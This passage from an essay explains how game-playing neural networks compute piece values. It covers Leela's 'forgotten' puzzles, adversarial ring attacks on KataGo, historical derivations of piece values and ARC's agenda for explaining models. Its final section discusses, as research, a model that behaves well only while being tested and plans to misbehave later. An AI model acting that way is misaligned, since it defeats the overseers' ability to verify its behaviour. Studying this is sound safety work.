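| Eye (a surrounded empty space) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Simple patterns that a program can detect by rule, such as four stones in a row, were easiest to read from the early layers, while the terms in the comments were easiest to read from later ones. Across all the words tested, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so very different kinds of training led to similar information inside the networks.

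Some of the low scores are probably due more to the comments than to the networks, since reviewers don't mention every eye that both players can see. Like the probes McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, these probes can't show that a network uses the information.

### Few studies of value heads or Stockfish

Almost all of this work studies the policy head, and very little traces how a network computes a score. The main exceptions are the appendix by Jenner and colleagues and the two value features found by Lin and colleagues. No study from 2026 seems to focus on a value head or to trace Stockfish's network from the board to the score.

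One likely reason is that moves are easier to trace. A move's final score depends on two squares, which gives researchers an obvious place to start. The value head in the Leela network from 2024 instead feeds 32 numbers from each of the 64 squares into a small network, so a feature anywhere on the board can affect the result directly.

Stockfish's network is much smaller and outputs only an evaluation, but most published attempts to understand it study it from the outside. In the forum thread *Neural nets, nodes to features?* (2023), the programmer Christopher Whittington describes fitting piece values to the scores of Stockfish and similar engines for eight phases of the game. Another thread, *Visualization of a NNUE*, has pictures of the weights inside networks of this type. These pictures can show that a bishop's weights are positive on some squares and negative on others, but not how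 the later layers combine them with everything else on the board.

### What a traced circuit leaves over

Even a complete trace of a network's computation would not explain why its weights have the values they do. Tracing Shannon's chess formula, for example, shows that a queen is worth nine points, but not why it is worth nine rather than eight.

Tracing a circuit in a neural network usually shows which weights produce an effect, but not why those weights have the sizes they do. In Maia-3, the layer-5 head lowers the score of an empty attack on a queen by 0.56 and of one on a rook by 0.13. A full trace of these effects would have the same limit. An explanation would need to account for the weights' combined effect on the score, because individual weights don't mean much on their own. In many parts of a network, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out gives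 the same output.

Tracing can still reduce how much is left to explain. Suppose researchers found that a network adds 0.4 pawns for every square a piece attacks. A queen attacking 22 squares would add 8.8 pawns, and a rook attacking 13 would add 5.2. Both pieces' values in that position would follow from how they move and a single weight, so only the weight would remain unexplained. Nobody has found such a circuit in Leela or Stockfish, but finding one could explain more than a fit to the network's scores.

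The rules can also explain the form of a circuit better than its strength. Some of Leela's attention heads link squares a knight's move apart because that is how knights move. But the rules don't directly determine how much an exposed king should count against an extra rook. Training determined that balance by fitting the weights to the games, so explaining it means explaining why those games turned out as they did.

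## When learned averages give the wrong answer

An average can be accurate overall and badly wrong for one recognisable kind of position. Suppose one side has a certain advantage in a million positions. In 999,000 of them its average result is +0.90, but in the other 1,000, which share another property, it is −0.90. The overall average is 0.898. A program that outputs 0.90 for all of them has almost no error for training to correct, yet it is wrong by 1.8 in each of the thousand exceptions. An opponent who knows about the exceptions can aim for them, making them come up far more often than once in a thousand.

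Exceptions like these are a good test of an explanation. The advantage's average of 0.90 doesn't show where they are, but an explanation of why the advantage usually wins should help locate them, because it has to name something the win depends on. Österlund suggests such a factor for Texel's penalty on b7 with a guess about poisoned pawns, which anyone with the games could check.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

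Sandmann and colleagues studied the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. They read a choice of move from each of its 15 layers using the logit lens, which skips the later layers. To read layer 8, for example, they set the output of every later attention head and feed-forward network to zero. The policy head then turned layer 8's activity into move probabilities as usual. Some versions of the technique train a translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that the researchers wanted to find.

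The choices read this way are good enough to play chess. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the input to around 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the complete network. In one puzzle, the winning move is a knight sacrifice. The input favours queen moves, the early layers favour captures, and layers 9 and 10 favour a check that loses the queen. The final output gives the sacrifice 88%.

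In other puzzles, the right move comes out on top in a middle layer and then loses its place. To collect these, the researchers searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for ones that met four conditions:

- The solution is at least three moves long, counting the opponent's, and isn't a mate in one.
- A weak network gives the right first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%, so the puzzle is hard but the line is forced.
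- The right first move is Leela's top choice at some layer but not in the output.
- Leela gives each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves are on the board.

They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Another 23,601 puzzles were just as hard for the weak network, and Leela solved them.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player falls behind in material along the way. In 68.3% of them, Leela plays a quiet move instead. The share of sacrifices is high partly because the researchers selected hard puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

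### Was the look-ahead at fault?

The look-ahead still worked in most of the forgotten puzzles tested, though the evidence is a little weaker than for the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles because a look-ahead failure was the obvious explanation. Patching the landing square of the third move had a clear effect on the right first move in 85.9% of the puzzles they tested. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

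It is harder to show that the look-ahead produced the right move in the middle layers. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles where the look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link that carries information from the third move's square back to the first displaced the right move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the other 4,095 links in the same head. Cutting that single link together with a similar one in the next layer raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because the information can travel by other routes. But a simpler process may have produced some of the right moves. About three-quarters of them are checks, and a layer that just scored checks higher would sometimes rank the right move first.

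The value head seems to be more accurate than the policy head on the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, it estimates a higher chance of winning for the player after the right move than after the move Leela chose. But the researchers had to play both moves on the board to make this comparison. The value head's estimate of the player's chance of winning averages only 21.6% in the puzzle position itself, compared with 75.6% after the right move.

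The 21.6% is low because the value head learned to predict the results of games that Leela plays. Its estimate for a position should therefore match the average over the moves Leela might choose:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$$

Here $V$ is the chance of winning, $\pi(m \mid s)$ is the policy head's probability for move $m$, and $s \to m$ is the position after that move. In the forgotten puzzles, the right move has an average probability of 16.9% and contributes 12.8 percentage points. The other moves contribute about 10 more, for a total of 23.0%, close to the value head's estimate of 21.6%. So that estimate is roughly right for how often Leela would win if it picked moves with these probabilities, but too low for a player who finds the right move.

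The training target doesn't cause these errors either. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move on average. Training would have pushed the network towards the solutions if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. During play, search corrects most of the errors. The engine finds the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it searches 2,048.

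### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe moves was overriding the solutions. They measured each layer's preferences with terms from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as king safety. They calculated how much each term would change on average if the layer chose the move. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The last few layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

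To test whether this preference causes the errors, they found the direction in the network's activity that most affects how much weight it gives the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activity in the opposite direction at the second-to-last layer, on all 64 squares. The modified network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength of the push. On the general set, it solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before, raising its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

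The researchers conclude that "safety priors", tendencies learned from what usually works, override the solutions, but the result can be read in other ways. In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles were ones where the logit lens had found no solution to override. Steering must therefore do more than stop the last layers from discarding a finished answer.

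The safety concepts might just make the network play more forcing moves. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a push towards such moves would help even if it were unrelated to safety. The researchers measured how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes these moves from the alternatives. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to recover more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety concepts recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicts, so the push towards forcing moves probably explains only part of the effect.

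The researchers also steered the network at layer 2, long before the override, and the results favour their view. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the middle layers rated the right move about as highly as before, and roughly three-quarters of the improvement came in the last layer.

Even if a preference for safety is the main cause, calling it only a prior would be misleading, because that suggests a fixed bias that one could subtract. Most of the override happens in the last layer, but that layer also adds about 600 rating points, which a fixed dislike of sacrifices couldn't do. Leela also plays most winning sacrifices correctly. The percentages for the general set imply that it solved about 2,300 puzzles with a sacrifice and forgot roughly 250.

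Someone who knew that safe moves usually work in Leela's training games could have predicted that its errors would often involve sacrifices, but not which 250 positions it would get wrong. Tracing the look-ahead would have led them to predict, wrongly, that Leela plays the move it has worked out. To predict individual errors, they would have to continue the trace through the last layer and show how the network weighs an attack against its risks, which nobody has done yet.

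### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, which is an empty point next to it. When two groups are trying to capture each other, the one with more liberties usually wins. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, can normally never be captured.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it. They had access to KataGo's outputs but not its weights. The first got KataGo to pass too early, and a simple rule was enough to stop it. The second got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it.

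This attacker won every test game against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. For most of a typical game, KataGo's value head puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the ring is captured.

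People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a strong go player, learned it from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Search fixes most of Leela's forgotten puzzles but not KataGo's weakness, probably because of differences in their value heads. After the right move in a forgotten puzzle, Leela's value head usually rates the position as good for the player who made it, so the search needs to look only one move ahead. KataGo's value head can stay wrong almost until the capture, so a search that starts much earlier keeps getting the same wrong evaluation.

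### A rule that never reaches the end

KataGo's author, David Wu, suggested a cause while posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. He thinks these networks learn something roughly like walking along a group in every direction, counting liberties and eyes until the group ends. A large ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has 8 liberties and the stones around it have 12. Counting the ring's liberties twice gives 16, so the ring appears to be winning a capturing race that it is losing.

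Wu estimates that the rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it miscounts a ring, the ring often survives. Under AlphaZero's squared error, predicting a certain win in a position that is a certain loss gives an error of 4, so doing it in one position in a thousand would add only 0.004 to the average error. Training therefore pushes the network only weakly to replace the rule with a more complicated one.

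In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one reader doubted that this fully explained the failures, because KataGo solves simpler problems about whether a group with liberties inside it survives. Wu replied that these successes support the theory, since KataGo solves such problems without a large ring and consistently fails with one, so the ring must be what matters. That is a good reason to think rings cause the failures, but it doesn't show that the network counts by moving along groups.

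In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another rule that fails on rings. An eye usually doesn't count if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but some ring-shaped groups survive with two such eyes. A network that relied on this rule would underrate those groups, whereas KataGo overrates its ring in the attack. The counting rule therefore explains the attack better, though a network could easily use both rules.

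Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions, one containing a ring and the other with the ring broken by a single different stone. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same parts. This suggests where to look for the cause, but it doesn't show what the network computes there.

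### Attempts to repair it

Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired networks and tried two repairs of their own (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

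As one defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other defence was to change the network's design. Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from convolutional layers, which mostly combine information from neighbouring points and so encourage the network to learn a rule that works its way along a group. The researchers therefore trained a go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

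The table shows how often ring attacks won, including the 27% that the research institute FAR.AI reports in its summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
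| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so small differences between the rows don't mean much. The repairs do make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the repaired network. The attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

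The new attackers mostly use rings of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside. A person who understands the original trick can handle all of these about equally well, but the repaired networks can't. One attacker also found a weakness that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

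The transformer's losses rule out convolutional layers as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think the likeliest remaining cause is self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never play an opponent that exploits its mistakes. The counting rule could still be right, since a transformer might learn it too. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups to cover with examples.

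Before the attack, anyone who knew that large rings were rare in KataGo's training could have listed them as a risk, along with every other rare shape. The counting rule is more specific, because it singles out large rings and implies that KataGo will overrate them. But Wu proposed it after seeing networks misjudge such groups, so it hasn't been shown to predict a failure beforehand. A stronger test would be to find the rule inside a repaired network and use it to predict which new rings the network will still misjudge.

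### Games without a queen or rook

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without a piece, often a queen or a rook. Values fitted to ordinary games don't carry over well to them. Pav's value for a queen falls from 9.6 pawns to 4.9 when the games begin with pieces missing, and a rook's falls from 4.6 to 3.6. If a side missing one pawn scores 40% and log-odds add up across pawns, the ordinary values predict that a side missing a queen will score 2% and a side missing a rook 13%. The values from the odds games predict 12% and 19%.

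The stage of the game doesn't explain the gap, because in Pav's human games a queen is worth more pawns early on, not fewer. One fit also uses games played by people, while the other uses games played by Stockfish. Nobody seems to have an explanation that would have predicted the gap.

Odds positions are also rare in the games that networks train on. The starting position without White's queen can arise legally if a black knight takes the queen before any pawn has moved and then returns to its starting square, but no sensible players would reach it. But rarity alone doesn't mean a network will misjudge these positions. Pálsson's retrained Stockfish network valued the queen almost normally without training on any position where only one side had one. KataGo's failure on rings is much larger, so accuracy depends on whether the learned rule still works in the new positions as well as on how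 often they came up in training.

A value head trained by self-play should also misjudge games played at odds, because it learns how positions turn out between equal players, and the player who gives odds is usually much stronger. Suppose the stronger player is a queen down and has two possible moves. A solid move would win 3% of games against an equal opponent and 10% against a beginner. A trap would win 1% against an equal opponent, who would see through it, but 40% against a beginner. The value head would rate the solid move higher, even if its estimates were perfectly accurate for equal players.

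Anyone who knows whose games the average describes can predict this mistake without looking inside the network. The same knowledge suggests training the value head on odds games against weaker opponents as a remedy.

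## Deriving piece values from the rules

An obvious way to derive a chess piece's value from the rules is to count the moves they allow it. Writers have tried this since the nineteenth century, and the results look better for pieces whose values the writers already knew than for new pieces.

### Counting moves on an empty board

Place a knight alone on the board, count its moves, and average over all 64 squares. It has two moves from a corner and eight from near the centre. There is also a shortcut. A jump of two squares one way and one square the other stays on the board from 6 × 7 = 42 starting squares, and a knight has eight such jumps, so its average is

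$$\frac{8 \times 42}{64} = 5.25$$

A similar count gives an average of 8.75 moves for a bishop. A rook has 14 moves from every square, and a queen, which can move like either piece, averages 22.75.

The order is sensible but the ratios are wrong. A bishop comes out at 1.67 knights, though players treat the two as about equal, and a queen comes out at 4.33 knights instead of three. With the knight set at 3, the bishop, rook and queen would be worth 5, 8 and 13. The Chess Variant Pages' *About the Values of Chess Pieces* concludes that the average works fairly well for pieces that move only short distances, but not for pieces that can cross the board.

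The count also doesn't give a value in pawns, because a pawn has few moves and much of its worth comes from the chance of becoming a queen. Even if the method gave the right ratios between the other pieces, it would only explain why a queen is worth three knights, not why it is worth nine pawns.

### Taylor's safe checks

H. M. Taylor published a correction in the *Philosophical Magazine* in 1876. If a piece and an enemy king are placed on random squares of an empty board, the chance that the piece gives check is its average number of moves divided by 63, so the ratios between pieces stay the same. Taylor then counted only safe checks, where the king can't capture the checking piece, which rules out checks from adjacent squares. A rook near the centre loses four of its 14 squares, and the rook's average over the whole board falls to 10.5. The bishop's average falls to 5.69 and the queen's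 to 16.19. The knight's stays at 5.25 because a knight never checks a king next to it.

The values of the knight, bishop, rook and queen are now in the ratio 12 : 13 : 24 : 37. If the knight is worth 3, the others are worth 3.25, 6 and 9.25, close to the values fitted to AlphaZero's games.

It is hard to see why a piece's value should depend on its chance of safely checking a randomly placed king. The statistician Jack Good, whom the Chess Programming Wiki quotes, called the change artificial but thought the resulting values were good. The values he gave, 12, 14, 22 and 40, differ from Taylor's and match the scale in Howard Staunton's *Chess-Player's Handbook*, which readers took as a record of experience.

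Edward Winter's *The Value of the Chess Pieces* prints a letter from Robert John McCrary that traces Staunton's scale to an 1817 book, in which Peter Pratt reached it after 40 pages of mathematical analysis. In 1805 Pratt had used different reasoning to produce two other scales, which valued a knight at 6 pawns and about 4.6 pawns. Taylor's agreement with Staunton was therefore largely agreement with another calculation rather than with experience, and that calculation was one of at least three Pratt had tried.

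### Allowing for other pieces

A more natural correction is to allow for other pieces in the way. Ralph Betza, who invents chess variants, worked one out in the 1970s. If each square is empty with probability $p$, a rook reaches a square $d$ steps away with probability $p^{\,d-1}$, because the squares in between must be empty. (The last square may be occupied, since attacking or defending a piece counts.)

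With the board half full, this gives a rook 6.0 squares and a bishop 4.75, which Betza thought much too low because the board empties as the game goes on. At $p = 0.68275$, or 20.3 pieces on the board, the rook gets 7.88 and the bishop 5.81. If a knight is worth 3, the rook is then worth 4.5 and the bishop 3.3. The Chess Variant Pages' *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility* calls these "just the right answers" and 0.68275 a possible "Magic Number". But adding the rook and bishop values gives the queen only 7.8. In *Ideal Values and Practical Values (part 4)*, Betza also warns that the calculation gives a piece's mobility, not its value.

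Taylor removed the squares closest to a piece, while Betza discounted the distant ones. Both corrections lower the values of long-range pieces and bring the bishop's value close to the knight's, but they have little else in common. Getting roughly the right values is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind either correction is right.

Later versions have more numbers to adjust. The programmer H. G. Muller, in *'ab-initio' piece values*, also counts the moves a piece will have after it moves:

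$$v(x) = n(x) + \alpha\,\bar{v}(x)$$

Here $n(x)$ is the number of moves from square $x$, $\bar{v}(x)$ is the average value of the squares it can move to, and $\alpha$ sets how much future moves count. A second constant, $\beta$, corresponds to Betza's $p$. With $\beta = 0.7$, the rook was too weak. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 improved the ratio of rook to bishop but made the bishop too strong compared with the knight.

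Another programmer in the discussion added extra weight for forward moves. This gave 2.8 for a knight, 5.1 for a rook, 9.1 for a queen and 0.97 for a pawn, although the bishop was too high at 4.1. The same programmer then found that the values were sensitive to small changes in the constants and definitions. A formula with three adjustable constants can match several of five known values without being right.

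Muller (2008), in *Piece Values*, raised this problem about a rival's theory, asking whether it could "PREdict" values or only "POSTdict" them. He thought four or six known values were too few to test any elaborate theory, and that the remedy was to measure more kinds of piece. A derivation from the rules should give a new piece's value before anyone has measured it, not just match known values as an explanation fitted afterwards does.

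### The price of two bishops

The best-known discovery about piece values after the traditional scale came from measurement. In 1999 the chess master Larry Kaufman published a study of nearly 300,000 games in which both players were rated at least 2300. He picked out positions where a particular material imbalance, such as a bishop against a knight, lasted for six half-moves, so that unfinished exchanges didn't count. To allow for differences in skill, he recorded how far players performed above or below their ratings.

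A single bishop and a single knight were worth the same to within a fiftieth of a pawn. But a player with both bishops had an additional advantage worth half a pawn on average, and more once half the pawns were gone. An earlier database study by Timoshchenko also found a bonus for the pair. Counting moves doesn't predict this bonus, because two bishops on an empty board have only twice the mobility of one.

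Kaufman offered two reasons. The first is that a bishop can attack squares of only one colour, so the opponent can play around a single bishop but not around two. The second is that two bishops on different colours are never redundant, whereas two knights or two rooks can end up guarding the same squares.

Both reasons imply that bishops on the same colour shouldn't earn the bonus. This seems to be right, since Muller found that three light-squared bishops and one dark-squared bishop earn it only once.

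Muller also tested the first reason with a bishop that can change colour by stepping one square backwards without capturing. According to Muller (2015), a pair of these is worth only about a third of a pawn more than an ordinary pair, and two knights gain about as much from the same extra move. So the colour restriction hardly weakens a pair of bishops, as the first reason predicts. The result is less informative about redundancy, because a player can keep the altered bishops on different colours.

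The same experiment implies that the colour restriction accounts for at most a fifth of the bishop's overvaluation in the empty-board count. In Elkies and Pell (1993), the mathematician Noam Elkies gives the restriction as the standard reason why a bishop is worth less than its mobility suggests. The altered bishops earn no pair bonus, so each is worth about (½ + ⅓) ÷ 2 = 0.4 pawns more than a single ordinary bishop, while the count overvalued the bishop by about two pawns.

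Kaufman also uses redundancy to explain why a rook's value changes. A rook is worth about 1.5 pawns more than a knight or single bishop while all the queens and rooks are on the board, and slightly more than 2 once the queens and a pair of rooks have gone. He suggests this is because a second rook often has no open file to use. He says the principle doesn't help with a queen against a rook and a minor piece, because an extra pair of rooks is redundant for both sides. Extra queens, though, should hurt the side that has two. The grandmaster Viktor Korchnoi believed this, but such positions were too rare for Kaufman to check.

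### The archbishop

An archbishop moves like a bishop or a knight. Ordinary chess doesn't have one, so there was no traditional value for a theory to match. On an empty board it averages 14 moves (8.75 as a bishop plus 5.25 as a knight), the same as a rook.

Muller (2023) measured the archbishop's value by having chess programs play themselves. One side starts with an archbishop and the other with something of similar value, such as a queen, and the programs play several hundred games from shuffled starting positions. Muller then removes a pawn from the winning side and repeats the match. In his illustration, the queen scores 62% against the archbishop, but the archbishop scores 54% when the queen's side is missing a pawn. The pawn changed the result by 16 percentage points, so the queen's original lead of 12 points over an even score was worth 0.75 pawns. With the queen at 9, Muller puts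 the archbishop at 8.25.

Each of the earlier calculations also gives a value for the archbishop. The table sets the knight at 3 throughout.

| Method | Bishop | Queen | Archbishop | Archbishop as a share of the queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on an empty board | 5.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 62% |
| Taylor's safe checks | 3.25 | 9.25 | 6.25 | 68% |
| Betza's count, board 68% empty | 3.3 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 81% |
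| Muller's matches | 3.0 | 9.0 | 8.25 | 92% |

The 8.0 in the first row is close to Muller's figure only because the method in that row overvalues every long-range piece. Taylor's method fits the queen best, but it puts the archbishop three points below the queen, while the gap measured in matches was 0.75. His method matches the values of the familiar pieces without capturing what makes a piece valuable.

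Pacey (2015) objected that a program with the wrong value for a piece will make bad trades, which would distort the measurements. But Muller got the same values from two programs about 400 Elo apart in strength, and at different playing speeds. His matches also reproduced Kaufman's value of half a pawn for the bishop pair. Both programs could still misjudge the archbishop in the same way, but an error large enough to make Taylor's figure correct seems unlikely.

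Other people who studied these pieces found the result hard to accept. The archbishop is usually compared with the chancellor, which combines a rook and a knight. According to the Chess Variant Pages, Reinhard Scharnagl used average mobility to value the archbishop at about 77% of a chancellor, while Muller put it above 97%. Nalls (2008) called such a small difference between the two pieces paradoxical. About two months later, Nalls (2008) reported in *Piece Values* that new test games were inconclusive but generally favoured Muller's model.

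To explain the archbishop's value, Muller (2011) first considered two weaknesses of the bishop that the archbishop doesn't share. The bishop is confined to one colour, and it can't force checkmate with only its king to help. But repairing either weakness didn't raise the bishop's value much. He then favoured the idea that bishop and knight moves work especially well together, and noted that an archbishop is very good at capturing chains of pawns. That may be true, but he arrived at it after seeing the result. Testing it would require predicting which other combinations of moves work well together, and then measuring them.

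Changing the board is another way to test a theory on a new case. Muller (2016) found that a single bishop is worth the same as a knight on the usual board, but half a pawn more on a board ten squares wide and eight deep. On the empty wider board, a bishop averages 9.8 moves and a knight 5.5, so the bishop's mobility rises from 1.67 knights to 1.78. Mobility alone would add about 0.2 pawns to a bishop worth 3, which is in the right direction but less than half the increase Muller found.

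### A formula that predicts without explaining

Muller had more success with pieces that jump a short distance, as a knight does. Muller (2008) reports that pieces with 4, 8, 16 and 24 possible jumps were worth about 140, 285, 630 and 1,140 centipawns. Doubling the number of jumps more than doubles the value. He fitted a formula to the results, where $N$ is the number of jumps:

$$\text{value} = \left(30 + \tfrac{5}{8}N\right)N$$

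This formula gives 130, 280, 640 and 1,080. It also predicts that a piece with 12 jumps should be worth 450 centipawns, so it could pass the test of predicting a new piece, but only by extending a curve fitted to measured values. Muller (2017) says he obtained the formula by fitting, and vickalan, in *Formula To Estimate a Leaping Piece's Value*, found that Muller later multiplied it by 1.05 and then by 1.1.

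In Muller's interpretation, an extra jump also makes the existing jumps more useful, because the piece can more easily get into position to use them. This would explain why the value rises faster than $N$, but not why the constants are 30 and 5/8. The formula also treats all jumps alike, but when he disabled the jumps of the 24-jump piece in turn, forward ones were worth about 5/3 as much as sideways or backward ones. A derivation must predict values successfully, but that is not enough. It would also have to get from the rules the empirical regularity among jumping pieces that the formula takes as given.

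### Exact averages from endgame tables

A computer can work out the consequences of the rules completely for positions with few pieces. An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a given set of pieces if both sides play perfectly. The program that builds it starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. A position is won for the side to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The program repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Such tables now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

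An average over a whole table has no sampling error, because no position is missing. Piece values fitted to it would be exact, but they would still depend on how much each position counts. Counting all positions equally would include many that no sensible game reaches, such as those where a queen stands undefended next to the enemy king. Weighting positions by how often they occur in games would make the values depend on the players again.

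Whether such an average explains anything depends on what an explanation is for. The average follows from the rules by deduction, which is what Hempel required of an explanation of a statistical regularity. But the deduction is a list of cases that doesn't show which features of the pieces matter. The knight's mobility is a small example of the difference. Adding up its moves from all 64 squares proves that the average is 5.25. The shortcut with 42 starting squares proves the same thing, and also shows how the answer depends on the jump and the size of the board. For a piece that jumps three squares one way and one the other, the shortcut gives 5 × 7 = 35 starting squares for each direction, so the average is 4.375.

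Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, spent years trying to extract something like that shortcut from endgame tables. He argued that people can follow a method only if it needs neither too much memory nor too much calculation, a range he called the "human window". This range excludes tablebases, which are nearly all memory, and deep searches, which are nearly all calculation.

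In the late 1970s Michie challenged the computer scientist Ross Quinlan to find rules for predicting, from features of the position, whether the knight's side in a rook-against-knight ending would lose within a fixed number of moves. Quinlan's program, ID3, learned a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the position. Such trees could be accurate but make little sense to a chess player. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, therefore had an expert divide an ending into smaller problems with familiar names, and the program learned a short tree for each. The expert could then read the result as chess advice.

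A readable rule can also show what would change if the pieces were different. If a rule depends on whether the knight can attack the king and rook at once, a reader can work out whether an archbishop could do the same. The reader can't work this out from the table. A program could build exact tables for endings with an archbishop, but that would measure the piece's value rather than predict it.

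## Facts about the data and facts about the computation

An endgame tablebase derives every result from the rules, because it assumes both sides play perfectly. In ordinary games, the result also depends on who is playing. If the players are programs, an analyst can inspect their code and weights, which together with the rules fully determine the results. For games between people, someone has to watch them play to find out the results.

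The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops methods for explaining neural networks, now uses this difference to decide what an explanation must derive and what it may take as given. Its researchers once expected to take the queen's value as given, but they had changed their minds by 2026.

### Matolcsi's argument

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and then wrote three posts about the obstacles in its plans. ARC recommends these posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025). At the time, ARC hoped to find an explanation for every behaviour of a neural network. Programs would find and use these explanations, so no person would need to understand them. One purpose was to distinguish a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only because people are testing it.

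Matolcsi starts with a regularity that no such explanation could account for. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". Obama won the 2008 election for political and economic reasons that had earlier causes, but none of that history is inside GPT-2. The network learned from text in which "Obama" usually followed "Barack", and an explanation has to accept this pattern in the data as an empirical regularity rather than derive it.

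"Obama" is an easy case, but Matolcsi's next premise is that nobody can say where such cases end. A model also learns from data that apples fall, and one could in theory work out the deeper cause from other facts the model has learned. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could separate a model's reasoning from its knowledge of the world in order to explain only the reasoning. A model's own habits may also have causes that it hasn't learned, just as people's habits have causes they are unaware of.

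The regularity "the model behaves well whenever testers ask it to" would also hold for a model that planned to misbehave later. Accepting it as one more pattern from the training data, without investigating further, would therefore defeat the purpose of the project. Matolcsi concludes that ARC needed a way to distinguish this case from "Obama" and didn't have one.

People can sometimes work with a blurred boundary. Chess players can't say exactly when the opening ends, but they can tell move 3 from move 30. ARC, however, wants a program to find the explanations, and a program has to handle the doubtful cases too. Matolcsi's second premise is therefore a more serious objection to ARC's plan than it would be to one that relied on a person's judgement.

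The first premise is weaker because the "Obama" example combines two facts. "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the text, which nothing inside GPT-2 explains, and GPT-2 outputs "Obama", which its weights explain completely. Similarly, an explanation of good behaviour such as honesty can assume that the training text contains many honest answers, but it still has to show how the model's computation produces honest answers.

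### What ARC now thinks about the queen

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC posted a reply to Matolcsi's essay. According to the reply, ARC had imagined in 2025 that it would treat some logical facts as inexplicable regularities, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. The researcher called this scary because, if ARC accepted the queen's value without explanation, it was hard to see why it shouldn't accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

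ARC no longer holds this view. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to learn regularities from data only when the inputs come from an unknown source. For example, ARC wants to be able to analyse a chess program and predict that losing its queen makes it 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent. (The figure is illustrative. It would mean that a program that normally won half its games would win about 1.9% of them without its queen.) The prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing a batch of games. This ambition comes from the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that analysing a network can predict its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) introduced the principle.

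How often a side without its queen wins is a computational fact, meaning that known rules and programs determine it entirely. It depends only on the rules, which two programs are playing, the set of starting positions and the programs' random numbers.

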